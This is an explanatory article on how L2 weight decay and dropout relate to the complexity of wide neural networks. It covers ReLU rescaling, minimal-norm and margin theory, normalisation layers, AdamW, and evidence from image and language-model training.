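# Do L2 weight decay and dropout track the true complexity of wide neural networks?

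## Weight norm, model complexity and network width

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. The goal is to do well on new examples, but a network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. The classical advice is to keep the network simple. Two common tools for this are weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training.

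The usual account of weight decay treats the size of the weights as a measure of complexity. The *Dropout* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes the inverse norm of the parameters as "a useful measure of simplicity". But as a network gets wider, the total size of its weights tends to grow while its error on new data tends to shrink. Either wider networks are more complex and still generalize better, or the size of the weights measures something other than complexity.

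### A two-layer network and its regularisers

Two layers of weights are enough to show the problem. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, write such a network as

f(x) = V[Ux]₊

Here x is a list of d input numbers, such as the pixels of an image, U is an h × d table of weights, and V is a c × h table of weights. Hidden unit i takes a weighted sum of the inputs, using row i of U, and applies the ReLU, [z]₊ = max(z, 0), which replaces negative sums with zero. It then multiplies the result by each weight in column i of V and adds the products to the c outputs. For classification, there is one output per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest output.

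The width of the network is h, the number of hidden units. With d inputs and c classes, the network has h(d + c) weights, plus a few constants that hardly affect the total. A network with 512 hidden units, trained on colour images of 28 × 28 pixels in ten classes, has about 1.2 million weights. A training set of 50,000 images has one image for every 24 of those weights. A network counts as wide when it has far more weights than training examples.

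Put all the weights of U and V into one long list w. The weight norm is

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

and the generalisation gap is

gap = error on new data − error on the training data.

An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared norm to the loss L, so that training minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ is a constant that the practitioner picks. Plain gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss, with a step size η. The slope of the penalty is λw, so the update becomes

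w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

Weight decay gets its name from the factor (1 − ηλ), which is slightly below one and so shrinks the weights at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this decay is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty to the loss. The two differ under Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient but not the direct shrinkage.

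Dropout leaves the loss alone and interferes with the hidden units. At each training step it replaces the output a of a hidden unit by

a′ = 0 with probability p, and a/(1 − p) otherwise.

Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average of a′ equal to a. Practitioners normally turn dropout off once training ends.

The intuition behind the L2 penalty comes from small linear models, and there it holds up. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* gives the example of two thermometers side by side, where the model has to predict the room temperature from both readings. Weights of 1 and 1 give sensible predictions, if on a doubled scale. Weights of 501 and −499 give nearly the same predictions on the training data, but they magnify any tiny disagreement between the instruments. The squared norms are 2 and 500,002, so even a very small λ rules out the bad solution. The same chapter fits 200 weights to 300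 noisy examples. Without a penalty the norm ends near 2 and the loss on fresh data usually between 1.1 and 1.9. With one, the norm ends near 1.2 and the loss between about 0.75 and 1.05. (Stopping the unpenalised run at its best moment does almost as well.)

In a linear model, unlike in a neural network, each function has exactly one list of weights, so the norm of the weights is also a property of the function.

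### Why counting weights fails

The obvious measure of a network's complexity is its number of weights. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1988) derived how many training examples are enough for good training performance to carry over to new data, and that figure grows with the number of weights. Their result therefore doesn't guarantee that a network with 24 weights per example will generalize.

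Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the idea that a network's capacity explains its performance by destroying the thing to be learned. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. Nothing connects a random label to its image, so the only way to get the labels right is to memorise them. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Some of the accuracies, in per cent:

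| Network and data | Labels | Regularisers | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 512 units, CIFAR-10 | true | none | 100.0 | 50.51 |
| | true | weight decay | 99.80 | 50.39 |
| | random | none | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | none | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| | true | weight decay | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| | random | none | 95.20 | 0.11 |
| | random | weight decay | 87.81 | 0.12 |
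| | random | weight decay and dropout | 91.18 | 0.09 |

The 512-unit network has the same number of weights in each of its table rows, but its gap grows from 49 points on true labels to 89 points on random labels. A measure that gives each architecture a single value cannot explain this increase.

Inception V3 still memorised 91% of a million random labels with both weight decay and dropout on. The one exception was AlexNet, an older image network, which failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay on, so decay can hinder memorisation in some networks. Weight decay also improved results on true ImageNet labels by seven points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the generalisation gap.

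They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can memorise any labels on n distinct points with d inputs. The construction projects the points onto a line, which takes d weights, then uses n thresholds to place n hidden units along the line so that each switches on just before its own point. Going from left to right, each new unit can correct the output at its point without changing the output at earlier ones, so n outgoing weights are enough to fit all the labels. For 50,000 colour images of 28 × 28 pixels, the total is about 102,000 weights, under a tenth of the number in the 512-unit network.

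Random labels show that one architecture can generalise well or badly depending on the data. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, instead kept the data fixed and varied the width. They trained two-layer networks with 4 to about 4,000 hidden units on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with no explicit regulariser. On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as the width increased further, even after the number of weights passed the 50,000 training examples at around 455 units. The classical expectation is that test error starts to rise once extra units can no longer improve the fit.

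They then tried to make the result fail on smaller training sets of 2,000 images. In one variant they relabelled the data with the predictions of a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10), so that a network of that size could fit the labels perfectly. Wider networks still did better. Making 5% of those labels random caused no significant overfitting. Adding weight decay, tuned on held-out data, improved the results slightly but did not remove the benefit of width. They guessed that the training algorithm itself tends to find solutions of low complexity in some sense, "perhaps norm", and that wider networks make solutions of lower complexity available.

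### Bartlett's case for small weights

That guess had a theorem behind it from the previous generation of networks. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than…*, studied networks of sigmoid units, which use a smooth S-shaped function where the running example uses the ReLU. Suppose the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. With m training examples, d inputs, ℓ layers and a constant c, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

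error on new data ≤ margin error + O((cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √(log d / m))

The margin error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right only narrowly. The width h appears nowhere.

The output unit adds up hidden units with a total weight of at most A. The average of a small, suitably chosen sample of those units approximates the whole sum. Width doesn't matter here because the sample size needed for a given accuracy depends on A, not on the number of hidden units. A very wide network with small total weight is therefore close to some narrow one.

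Bartlett took this as support for weight decay and for early stopping, which means halting training before the weights grow large. The argument is good, but it depends on A staying small. If a network becomes ten times wider and its typical weight stays the same size, A becomes ten times larger, and the last term of the bound for a two-layer network grows a thousandfold. The theorem also uses the sum of absolute weights at each unit, whereas weight decay uses the sum of squared weights over the whole network. Finally, an upper bound on error can be true but far too loose to explain why one network performs better than another.

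### The complexity of a function

The true complexity of a network is the complexity of the function its weights encode, but weights with different norms can encode the same function. In f(x) = V[Ux]₊, multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, because the ReLU preserves the factor of 10 and the two changes cancel. If the incoming and outgoing weights each start with norm 1, the unit's contribution to the squared norm rises from 2 to 100.01.

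*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) describes a further problem with using the weight norm to measure complexity. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling toward zero as the outputs grow, so once a network classifies every training example correctly, more training just increases the weights. The raw norm then mostly reflects how long the network was trained. The paper proposes comparing norms only relative to the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes.

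A definition that avoids the weights altogether starts from description length, the number of bits it takes to state something. Compare two strings of a thousand digits:

0101010101010101… (the same pair, 500 times)

0110100011011101… (a thousand coin flips)

A very short program prints the first string. The second almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string or computes a given function. It depends a little on the programming language, by an amount that stays fixed as the strings get longer.

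Description length can distinguish the networks in the random-label experiment that fit random labels from those that fit true ones. Writing down a random choice among ten classes for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces all those labels from the images encodes the whole list, so no description of the network can be much shorter than that. True labels follow patterns, and a network that has learned those patterns may have a much shorter description, even with the same number of weights.

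There is also a theorem that connects short descriptions to small gaps. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses it to argue that the random-label results never required anyone to rethink generalisation, because it charges a network for the function it ended up with and ignores the functions it could have learned. If K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained network given its architecture, then with probability at least 1 − δ

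error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

With K = 166,000 and m = 50,000, the last term exceeds 1, so the theorem correctly gives the memorising network no guarantee. But it guarantees a gap under ten percentage points from 50,000 examples only if K is below roughly 1,400 bits.

Nobody can compute K exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in general. The theorem is still usable because any compressed file that reproduces the network gives an upper limit on K.

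A short description is not necessarily true. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that every learning algorithm relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. A preference for short programs helps when the data contain short patterns.

### Three tests and two questions

In 2017, Neyshabur and colleagues described what a useful complexity measure should do. Their expectations and the rescaling trick give three tests.

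- Rescaling: two networks that compute the same function should get the same value.
- Random labels: a network that has memorised random labels should get a higher value than one trained on the true labels.
- Width: as width changes, the value should move in step with the generalisation gap, falling where the gap falls.

The number of weights fails the random-label and width tests of a complexity measure, and the raw weight norm fails the rescaling test. Divided by the margin, the norm passes the random-label test. In the 2017 experiments it was higher for networks that had memorised random labels than for networks trained on true labels, at every training set size. The width result was mixed because the margin-adjusted L2 norm fell up to 128 hidden units on MNIST, then rose while test error kept improving. Two alternatives to the norm are the distance of the trained weights from their random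 starting values and the information in the weights, meaning how much they reveal about the training set. Both need to be put through the same tests.

Whether the norm of a trained network tracks the complexity of its function is a separate question from whether penalising the norm during training produces a simpler function. Arguments about weight decay often confuse the two, but they can have different answers. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the norm but not the function, so the norm is an unreliable measure of complexity. Training with an L2 penalty removes this freedom, because the penalty is lowest when the unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. If training fully minimises the penalty for the function it learns, the network reaches that function's minimal norm, the smallest norm with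 which any network of that architecture can compute it. The minimal norm is a property of the function, and it might track complexity even if the norm of an unpenalised network does not.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to MNIST, taking the solution with the smallest norm. Its norm was about 220 and its test error was 1.2%. When they first preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the smallest norm rose to 390 but the test error halved. This is a good reason to be wary of comparing norms between models. It is weaker evidence against penalising the norm within one model, because the two models have different inputs, so their weights are not in the same units.

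An earlier report found that weight decay sometimes helps a network fit its training data. So when test accuracy improves under weight decay, possible reasons include a simpler function and easier optimisation. Dropout raises only the question of its effect on training, because it has no quantity of its own, like the weight norm, that can be measured in a trained network.

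## What an L2 penalty charges a network for

An L2 penalty really does limit the function in ridge regression, which is linear regression with the penalty added. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

With a single input, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares slope by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the squared inputs. With several inputs, the same factor applies along each principal direction of the data, and s measures how much the data vary in that direction. With λ = 10, ridge regression keeps 99% of the slope in a direction where s is 1,000 and 9% in one where s is 1. For the two thermometers, the low-variation direction is the tiny difference between the readings, which is where the weights of 501 and −499 came from.

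A small norm also guarantees that a linear model's output changes slowly, because its outputs at two inputs differ by at most ‖w‖ times the distance between the inputs. In exchange, the model fits its training data a little worse. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trace the idea of penalizing the norm to Tikhonov's 1943 work on unstable equations, and name a 1991 paper by Krogh and Hertz as one of the first systematic studies of it in neural networks. Neither guarantee carries over to neural networks unchanged.

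### The minimal norm of a ReLU network

In the two-layer network f(x) = V[Ux]₊, let u be the incoming weights of one hidden unit and v its outgoing weights. Rescaling the unit multiplies u by a positive number a and divides v by a. The L2 penalty for that unit is then λ times

½(a²‖u‖² + ‖v‖²/a²)

Take a unit with ‖u‖ = 8 and ‖v‖ = 2. At a = 1 the expression equals 34. At a = ½ both norms are 4 and it equals 16. At a = ¼ the norms are 2 and 8 and it is back at 34. The lowest value, 16, is the product of the two norms, 8 × 2. This holds for every unit, because (p − q)² is never negative, so ½(p² + q²) is at least pq, with equality when p = q. Rescaling never changes the product. Adding up the units, the smallest penalty that rescaling can reach is

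λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ‖

Neyshabur and colleagues used this argument in their 2015 paper to prove that, for a network with one output, penalising the squares of all the weights gives the same solutions as a different-looking problem. In that problem each unit's incoming weights have norm at most 1, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. The L2 penalty on weights has become an L1 penalty on units. (With several outputs, the sum runs over the norms ‖vᵢ‖, a penalty that statisticians call the group lasso.)

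Suppose the incoming weights are fixed and the penalty applies only to the outgoing weights. Replacing one unit with outgoing weight 1 by a hundred copies with weight 0.01 each reduces a squared penalty from 1 to 0.01, while an absolute-value penalty stays at 1. A squared penalty also pulls on a weight less as the weight shrinks, so it rarely removes anything completely. An absolute-value penalty pulls equally hard at every size, so it can bring a unit that contributes too little all the way to zero.

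Copying a unit also shows how far the measured norm can exceed the minimum for the same function. For a single unit with incoming and outgoing norms of 1, half the squared norm is 1. A hundred identical units that together compute the same function, each with both norms at 0.1, also total 1. If they instead have incoming norms of 1 and outgoing norms of 0.01, the function is unchanged but the total is about 50.

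The minimal norm of a function accounts for merging copies as well as rescaling units, and it cannot rise with width. If a 512-unit network computes a function at its minimal norm, adding 512 units whose weights are all zero changes neither the function nor the norm, so a 1,024-unit network can compute that function with a norm no larger. The smallest norm that fits a given training set cannot rise either, and it may fall, since a wider network can compute more functions. Neyshabur and colleagues also showed that with n training examples and one output, some best solution always has at most n + 1 units, so beyond that width the penalised problem is equivalent to that of an infinitely wide network.

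Without the ReLU, a case that matters later for language models, the network multiplies its input by the matrix W = VU. The smallest value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all ways of factoring W is its trace norm, the sum of its singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its separate directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Penalising the trace norm pushes weak directions to zero, so an L2 penalty on U and V tends to lower the rank of W.

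### Margins, and how long the penalty takes to act

For classification, the counterpart of a small norm is a large margin. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, consider two classes with labels +1 and −1 and define the normalised margin as the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) on the training set once the whole list of weights has been scaled to norm 1. They proved that as λ shrinks toward zero, the best solution of the penalised loss reaches the largest normalised margin that the architecture allows. The proof covers ReLU networks of any depth, as long as multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. For a two-layer network with margin γ, the loss behaves roughly like

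exp(−γ‖w‖²) + λ‖w‖²

A two-layer network with normalised margin γ needs a squared norm of 1/γ to bring its smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) up to 1, so maximising γ is equivalent to minimising the norm needed to do this. A larger γ also lets the network reach the same loss with a smaller norm, which is why the L2 penalty favours it.

Wei and colleagues also proved that the largest margin cannot fall as width increases, because a wider network can always implement the narrower one. Their bound on test error shrinks as the margin grows, so widening the network never makes the bound worse. In linear models, by contrast, the corresponding bound can get worse, because adding features makes the input vectors longer.

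In one constructed example, the penalty changes what a network learns. The inputs have d coordinates, and only the first two carry information about the label. A penalised network with four or more hidden units needs a number of examples proportional to d. A fixed-kernel method, which approximates a very wide unpenalised network whose weights barely move from their random start, needs on the order of d². In a simulation with 200 examples, the penalised network ended with a larger margin and better test accuracy than an unpenalised one with the same starting weights. Those weights were large, which favours the penalty because an unpenalised network hardly changes its hidden units from such a start.

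These theorems describe the best possible solution, which training may never reach. Wei and colleagues' proof that gradient descent finds it covers only infinitely wide two-layer networks, with some added noise. Weight decay also acts gradually. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so decay needs on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to have much effect.

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, found that image classifiers reached their best test accuracy after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), across six orders of magnitude of ηλ. When they trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 for a fixed 200 passes over the data, one value of λ was best and smaller ones did worse. When they instead trained for 0.1/λ passes, accuracy stayed flat from small λ down to the smallest they tried, often above the accuracy with no penalty.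 In ridge regression, the solution approaches the unpenalised one as λ vanishes, but a network trained for long enough seems to reach a different one, which agrees with the margin theorem. However, training for 0.1/λ passes already takes 1,000 passes at λ = 0.0001, and about 300 is usual for these models. So tuning the penalty's strength is probably, in good part, a way of matching its speed to the length of training.

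### Networks that ignore the size of their weights

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which make the minimal norm of the weights feeding into them meaningless. Batch normalisation takes the weighted sum entering a hidden unit, subtracts its mean over a batch of training examples, and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the weights doubles the sum, its mean and its standard deviation, so the result is the same. Layer normalisation works similarly across the units of a layer, one example at a time.

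van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out what follows for weight decay. If the function doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, any function can have any norm, down to almost zero, and the penalty cannot prefer one function to another. He concluded that it has "no regularizing effect" there. It does affect training, because the size of the weights determines how far each step turns them.

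A normalised unit with weights (3, 4) has norm 5. Its gradient length is inversely proportional to its norm, so if the gradient would have length 1 at norm 1, it has length 0.2 here. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights because lengthening them doesn't change the function. With η = 0.1, the step has length 0.02 and turns the weights by 0.02/5 = 0.004 radians. Halving the weights to (1.5, 2) leaves the function unchanged but doubles the gradient length to 0.4 and the step length to 0.04. The turn is then 0.04/2.5 = 0.016 radians, four times as large. The size of the turn therefore depends on the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖². Under Adam, which makes the step length nearly independent of the gradient's size, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

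Because the steps are perpendicular to the weights, each one makes the weights slightly longer, by Pythagoras. With these numbers a step adds η²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, and decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two balance when

‖w‖⁴ = η/(2λ)

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the squared norm settles at 10 and the effective learning rate at 0.01. If λ is four times larger, the squared norm settles at 5 and the effective learning rate at 0.02, so each training step turns the weights further. The norm of such a layer at the end of training mostly reflects the optimiser's settings, so we learn little about two networks' functions by comparing this norm between them.

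van Laarhoven checked this on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network over a grid of values for η and λ. Where training had time to settle, the norms followed the predicted pattern, and test error was roughly constant along lines of equal effective learning rate. When he rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every update, changing λ made almost no difference until λ was very large.

### L2 penalty and decoupled decay under Adam

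Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and divides by √v. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, noticed that common software added an L2 penalty to the loss under Adam and called it weight decay, although the two differ for that optimiser. Leaving out a small constant, the updates for a weight θ are

penalty inside Adam: θ ← θ − η(m + λθ)/√v

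decoupled decay (AdamW): θ ← θ − ηm/√v − ηλθ

Suppose two weights both equal 1 and their gradients are typically 0.1 and 0.001, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001. At each step, an L2 penalty inside Adam shrinks the first weight by one part in a million and the second by one part in ten thousand. AdamW's weight decay shrinks both by one part in ten million. Loshchilov and Hutter found that decoupling weight decay from the gradient update made Adam generalise much better on image classification, and AdamW is now standard for language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ.

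AdamW shrinks every weight by the same proportion, but this is not equivalent to a uniform L2 penalty. When the penalty is part of the loss that Adam minimises, the weights stop drifting where the average gradient of L + (λ/2)‖w‖² is zero, just as under plain gradient descent, so the argument for the minimal norm still holds. Under AdamW they stop where the loss gradient equals −λ√v·w, which is the condition for an L2 penalty with a separate coefficient λ√v for each weight, larger where the gradients are larger. So AdamW does not push a network exactly toward the minimal norm for its function, even without normalisation layers.

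### Image networks

D'Angelo and colleagues tested whether a small final norm explains why weight decay helps image networks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with large and small learning rates, then cut every run to the same very small rate after 250 epochs. Runs with the same λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. Only runs that had started with a large learning rate got the best results. The penalised loss therefore cannot explain the difference in test error.

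Their explanation is that weight decay keeps the cross-entropy above zero by stopping the weights from growing. The gradients therefore keep varying between training examples, and a large learning rate turns this variation into lasting noise. They conjecture that the noise favours networks whose outputs change little when the weights change slightly. In their Tiny-ImageNet runs, this sensitivity fell steadily as ηλ rose. Test error depended mainly on ηλ and was lowest at ηλ ≈ 0.005. The effective learning rate in the worked example above also depends only on ηλ, since it settles at √(2ηλ). Weight decay here leads to a function that generalises better, but the final weight norm does not show which function that is.

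### Language models that see each text once

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, and its loss is the cross-entropy per token, in nats. Developers usually train on so much text that the model sees most of it only once, which leaves little to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues found a generalisation gap close to zero even without weight decay, but decay still lowered the final training loss of their 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models.

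They then removed the decay and adjusted the learning rate during training so that η/‖w‖ followed the same path as in a run with decay, and the loss curves matched. However, runs without decay diverged in bfloat16, a low-precision number format that makes training more efficient. A plain L2 penalty gave the same benefit as decoupled decay, so the distinction mattered little here.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this much more thoroughly in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, with 26 matched comparisons on models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and three optimisers. Runs with the same ratio of learning rate to weight norm had nearly the same loss throughout training, even when their learning rates and weight norms were very different. The median difference was 0.0025 and none reached 0.005, while changing only the random seed in one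 of their main set-ups produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016. A run without weight decay reproduced the loss of an AdamW run with λ = 0.1 to within 0.0048.

These models are transformers, which are not exactly invariant to the scale of their weights, so the result doesn't follow from the symmetry that van Laarhoven used. Liu and colleagues found that making the network closer to scale-invariant, by fixing some of its adjustable gains, made the match worse. Why the match is so good remains an open question. They also got better results than ordinary weight decay by letting the weights grow faster late in training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that smaller weights are the goal. Their claim covers only loss curves, and two runs with equal loss may have learned different functions.

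Experiments on the timing of decay support a similar conclusion. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a roughly fixed size. They applied decay for the first 44% of training and then turned it off. At that point the loss was 0.26 nats higher than in a run without decay. It fell below that run's loss only after 73% of training and finished 0.0275 nats lower, while the best constant decay lowered the final loss by about 0.001 nats. In smaller tests, a window of decay that shrank the weights by the same factor but started at 60% of training made the final loss worse.

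They also trained a 162-million-parameter model with its weight norms held fixed, replaying the relative step sizes from a run with early decay. This still reproduced the gain, at 0.022 nats against 0.017 in the original run. They ran most configurations only once. With AdamW, early decay helped at 162 million parameters but not at 405 million.

If decay acts mainly through step sizes, its benefit should depend on how good the learning-rate schedule already was, and results on unseen text are mixed. *AlphaDecay* (2025) reports lower validation loss with decay than without at every model size tested. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports no benefit for a 1-billion-parameter model trained for one pass over 96 billion tokens, and faster convergence without decay. According to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), a learning rate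 tuned at one width works well at another only if the amount the weights shrink per step doesn't depend on the learning rate. Weight decay then keeps networks of different widths learning at comparable speeds.

### Language models that reread the same text

Overfitting returns when a network trains repeatedly on a small dataset, and weight decay matters again. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* also includes a run over 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times, which equals the total training in the single pass through 96 billion. With the repeated data, removing weight decay severely hurt the ordinary next-token model's validation loss and benchmark scores.

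Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens. With the usual decay of 0.1, the largest model did worse than one less than half its size, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes. Once they tuned decay as well, loss fell steadily with model size. These were the best settings:

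| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes | Weight decay λ | Shrinkage per step, ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.0032 |

The coefficient quadruples from top to bottom, but the best learning rate fell as it rose. AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, and that product stays within a factor of two, so the larger coefficients are weak evidence that larger models need much more regularization. There is firmer evidence that every model did best with far more decay than the default.

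Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found the same with 100 million tokens and a 257-million-parameter model. Tuning decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes cut validation loss from 3.88 to 3.42. In a cleaner test, they copied only the strong decay into a model that learns by filling in masked words, and its loss fell from 3.60 to 3.48. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the fitted overfitting coefficient by about 70% on repeated text, but made the loss worse at every budget when the model saw the text only once.

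Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that weight decay changes the function, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. They trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay, then trained them further on other tasks. More decay steadily narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. It also lowered the effective rank of the matrices that determine which earlier words the model attends to, by about half at λ = 1.0. The trace-norm result predicts this drop, because each of these matrices is a product of two weight matrices. But they were still close to full rank at the default λ of 0.1, and another product of weight matrices stayed close to full rank even at 1.0.

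Han and colleagues also found that a model with lower loss isn't always better. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, 2.609 against 2.621 with 0.3, but the model with 0.3 did better after further training on reasoning tasks. This would be surprising if weight decay only changed the path of the loss.

### When the penalty limits the function

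An L2 penalty limits the function directly only if the output depends on the scale of the weights and training lasts long enough for the weights to shrink. Ridge regression meets both conditions. A plain ReLU network can meet them too, and the penalty then effectively penalises the product of each unit's incoming and outgoing weight norms. Extra width cannot raise the minimal norm needed to represent a given function, which makes that norm a serious candidate for measuring complexity. When weights feed into a normalisation layer, the penalty does not directly limit the function, and any effect on test error comes through the size and noise of the training steps.

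Large language models fall somewhere in between. On fresh text, the matched-rate experiments are strong evidence that decay works mostly by changing the steps. D'Angelo and colleagues went further in their abstract, calling decay "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but softened this to "seldom" in their conclusion. The softer claim fits the repeated-text results better, since strong decay there prevents overfitting that the default amount does not, though it is less clear how. One could test this by training on repeated text without decay, adjusting the learning rate so that η/‖w‖ follows the path of a strongly decayed run, and comparing validation loss. If the model overfits anyway, then decay limits the function in a way that step size alone cannot explain.

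## What dropout charges a network for, compared with L2

Dropout adds no term to the loss, but it penalises the network for how much its output varies when units are switched off at random during training. An output that varies around the right answer has a larger average error than one that stays on it. Averaging the loss over the dropout noise gives a formula for this extra error, which can be compared directly with an L2 penalty.

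### Dropout on the inputs of a linear model

A linear model with a single input of 2 and a weight of 3 predicts 6. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1. Dropout with p = 0.5 turns the input into 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the prediction is either 0 or 12. The squared errors are then 25 and 49, which average 37. The extra 36 is the square of the product of the input and the weight.

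In general, dropout leaves the average of an input x unchanged and gives it a variance of x² · p/(1 − p). The noise on different inputs is independent, so the variances add up, and the average squared error on one example is

(y − w·x)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ xⱼ²wⱼ²

Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, trace this result to several papers of 2013 and 2014, including one by Wager, Wang and Liang. Over a whole training set, dropout on the inputs amounts to an L2 penalty in which the coefficient for the weight on input j is proportional to sⱼ, the sum of that input's squared values.

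Changing an input's units changes the L2 penalty but not the dropout penalty. If someone records a length in centimetres instead of metres, the input grows by a factor of 100 and the weight shrinks by the same factor to compensate. The product xⱼwⱼ stays the same, and so does the dropout penalty, but a plain L2 penalty on that weight falls by a factor of 10,000.

Dropout also differs from L2 in how much it shrinks the slopes of weak and strong inputs. With one input, ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares slope, so it shrinks the slopes of weak inputs the most. Replacing λ with the dropout coefficient makes this fraction 1 − p, whatever s is. Dropout therefore shrinks all the slopes by the same proportion, as long as the inputs are uncorrelated.

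Correlated inputs are different, because their noise averages out. If k identical copies of an input split the weight equally, the model keeps a fraction k/(k + p/(1 − p)) of the slope. At p = 0.5 that is a half for one copy, two thirds for two copies and 99% for a hundred. Dropout would still heavily penalize the two-thermometer solution with weights of 501 and −499, because the noise doesn't average out when the weights are that large and opposite. But for a given slope, the dropout penalty does shrink as copies are added, and so does the ridge regression penalty. The two penalties differ in a hidden layer, where every copy of a unit needs its own incoming weights, which L2 also penalizes.

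### Dropout on a hidden layer

In the two-layer network f(x) = V[Ux]₊, let uᵢ be the incoming weights of unit i, vᵢ its outgoing weights and aᵢ its output, or activation. Applying dropout to the hidden units and repeating the calculation gives

squared loss + p/(1 − p) · Σ ‖vᵢ‖² · mean(aᵢ²)

where the mean runs over the training examples. Arora and colleagues derive this form and show that it bounds the generalisation gap under some conditions on the data. The formula is exact for the squared loss when dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. For other losses, such as cross-entropy, the noise still costs something but the expression is no longer this simple.

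We can compute this penalty for any trained network, even one trained without dropout, so it is a candidate measure of complexity. It passes the rescaling test because any factor that multiplies mean(aᵢ²) also divides ‖vᵢ‖².

Dropout's penalty fails to track complexity when units are copied. Replacing one unit with a hundred identical units that each contribute a hundredth of its output leaves the function unchanged, but each copy's penalty is a ten-thousandth of the original, so the total falls to a hundredth. Under L2, the smallest possible penalty for the hundred copies is exactly that of the single unit.

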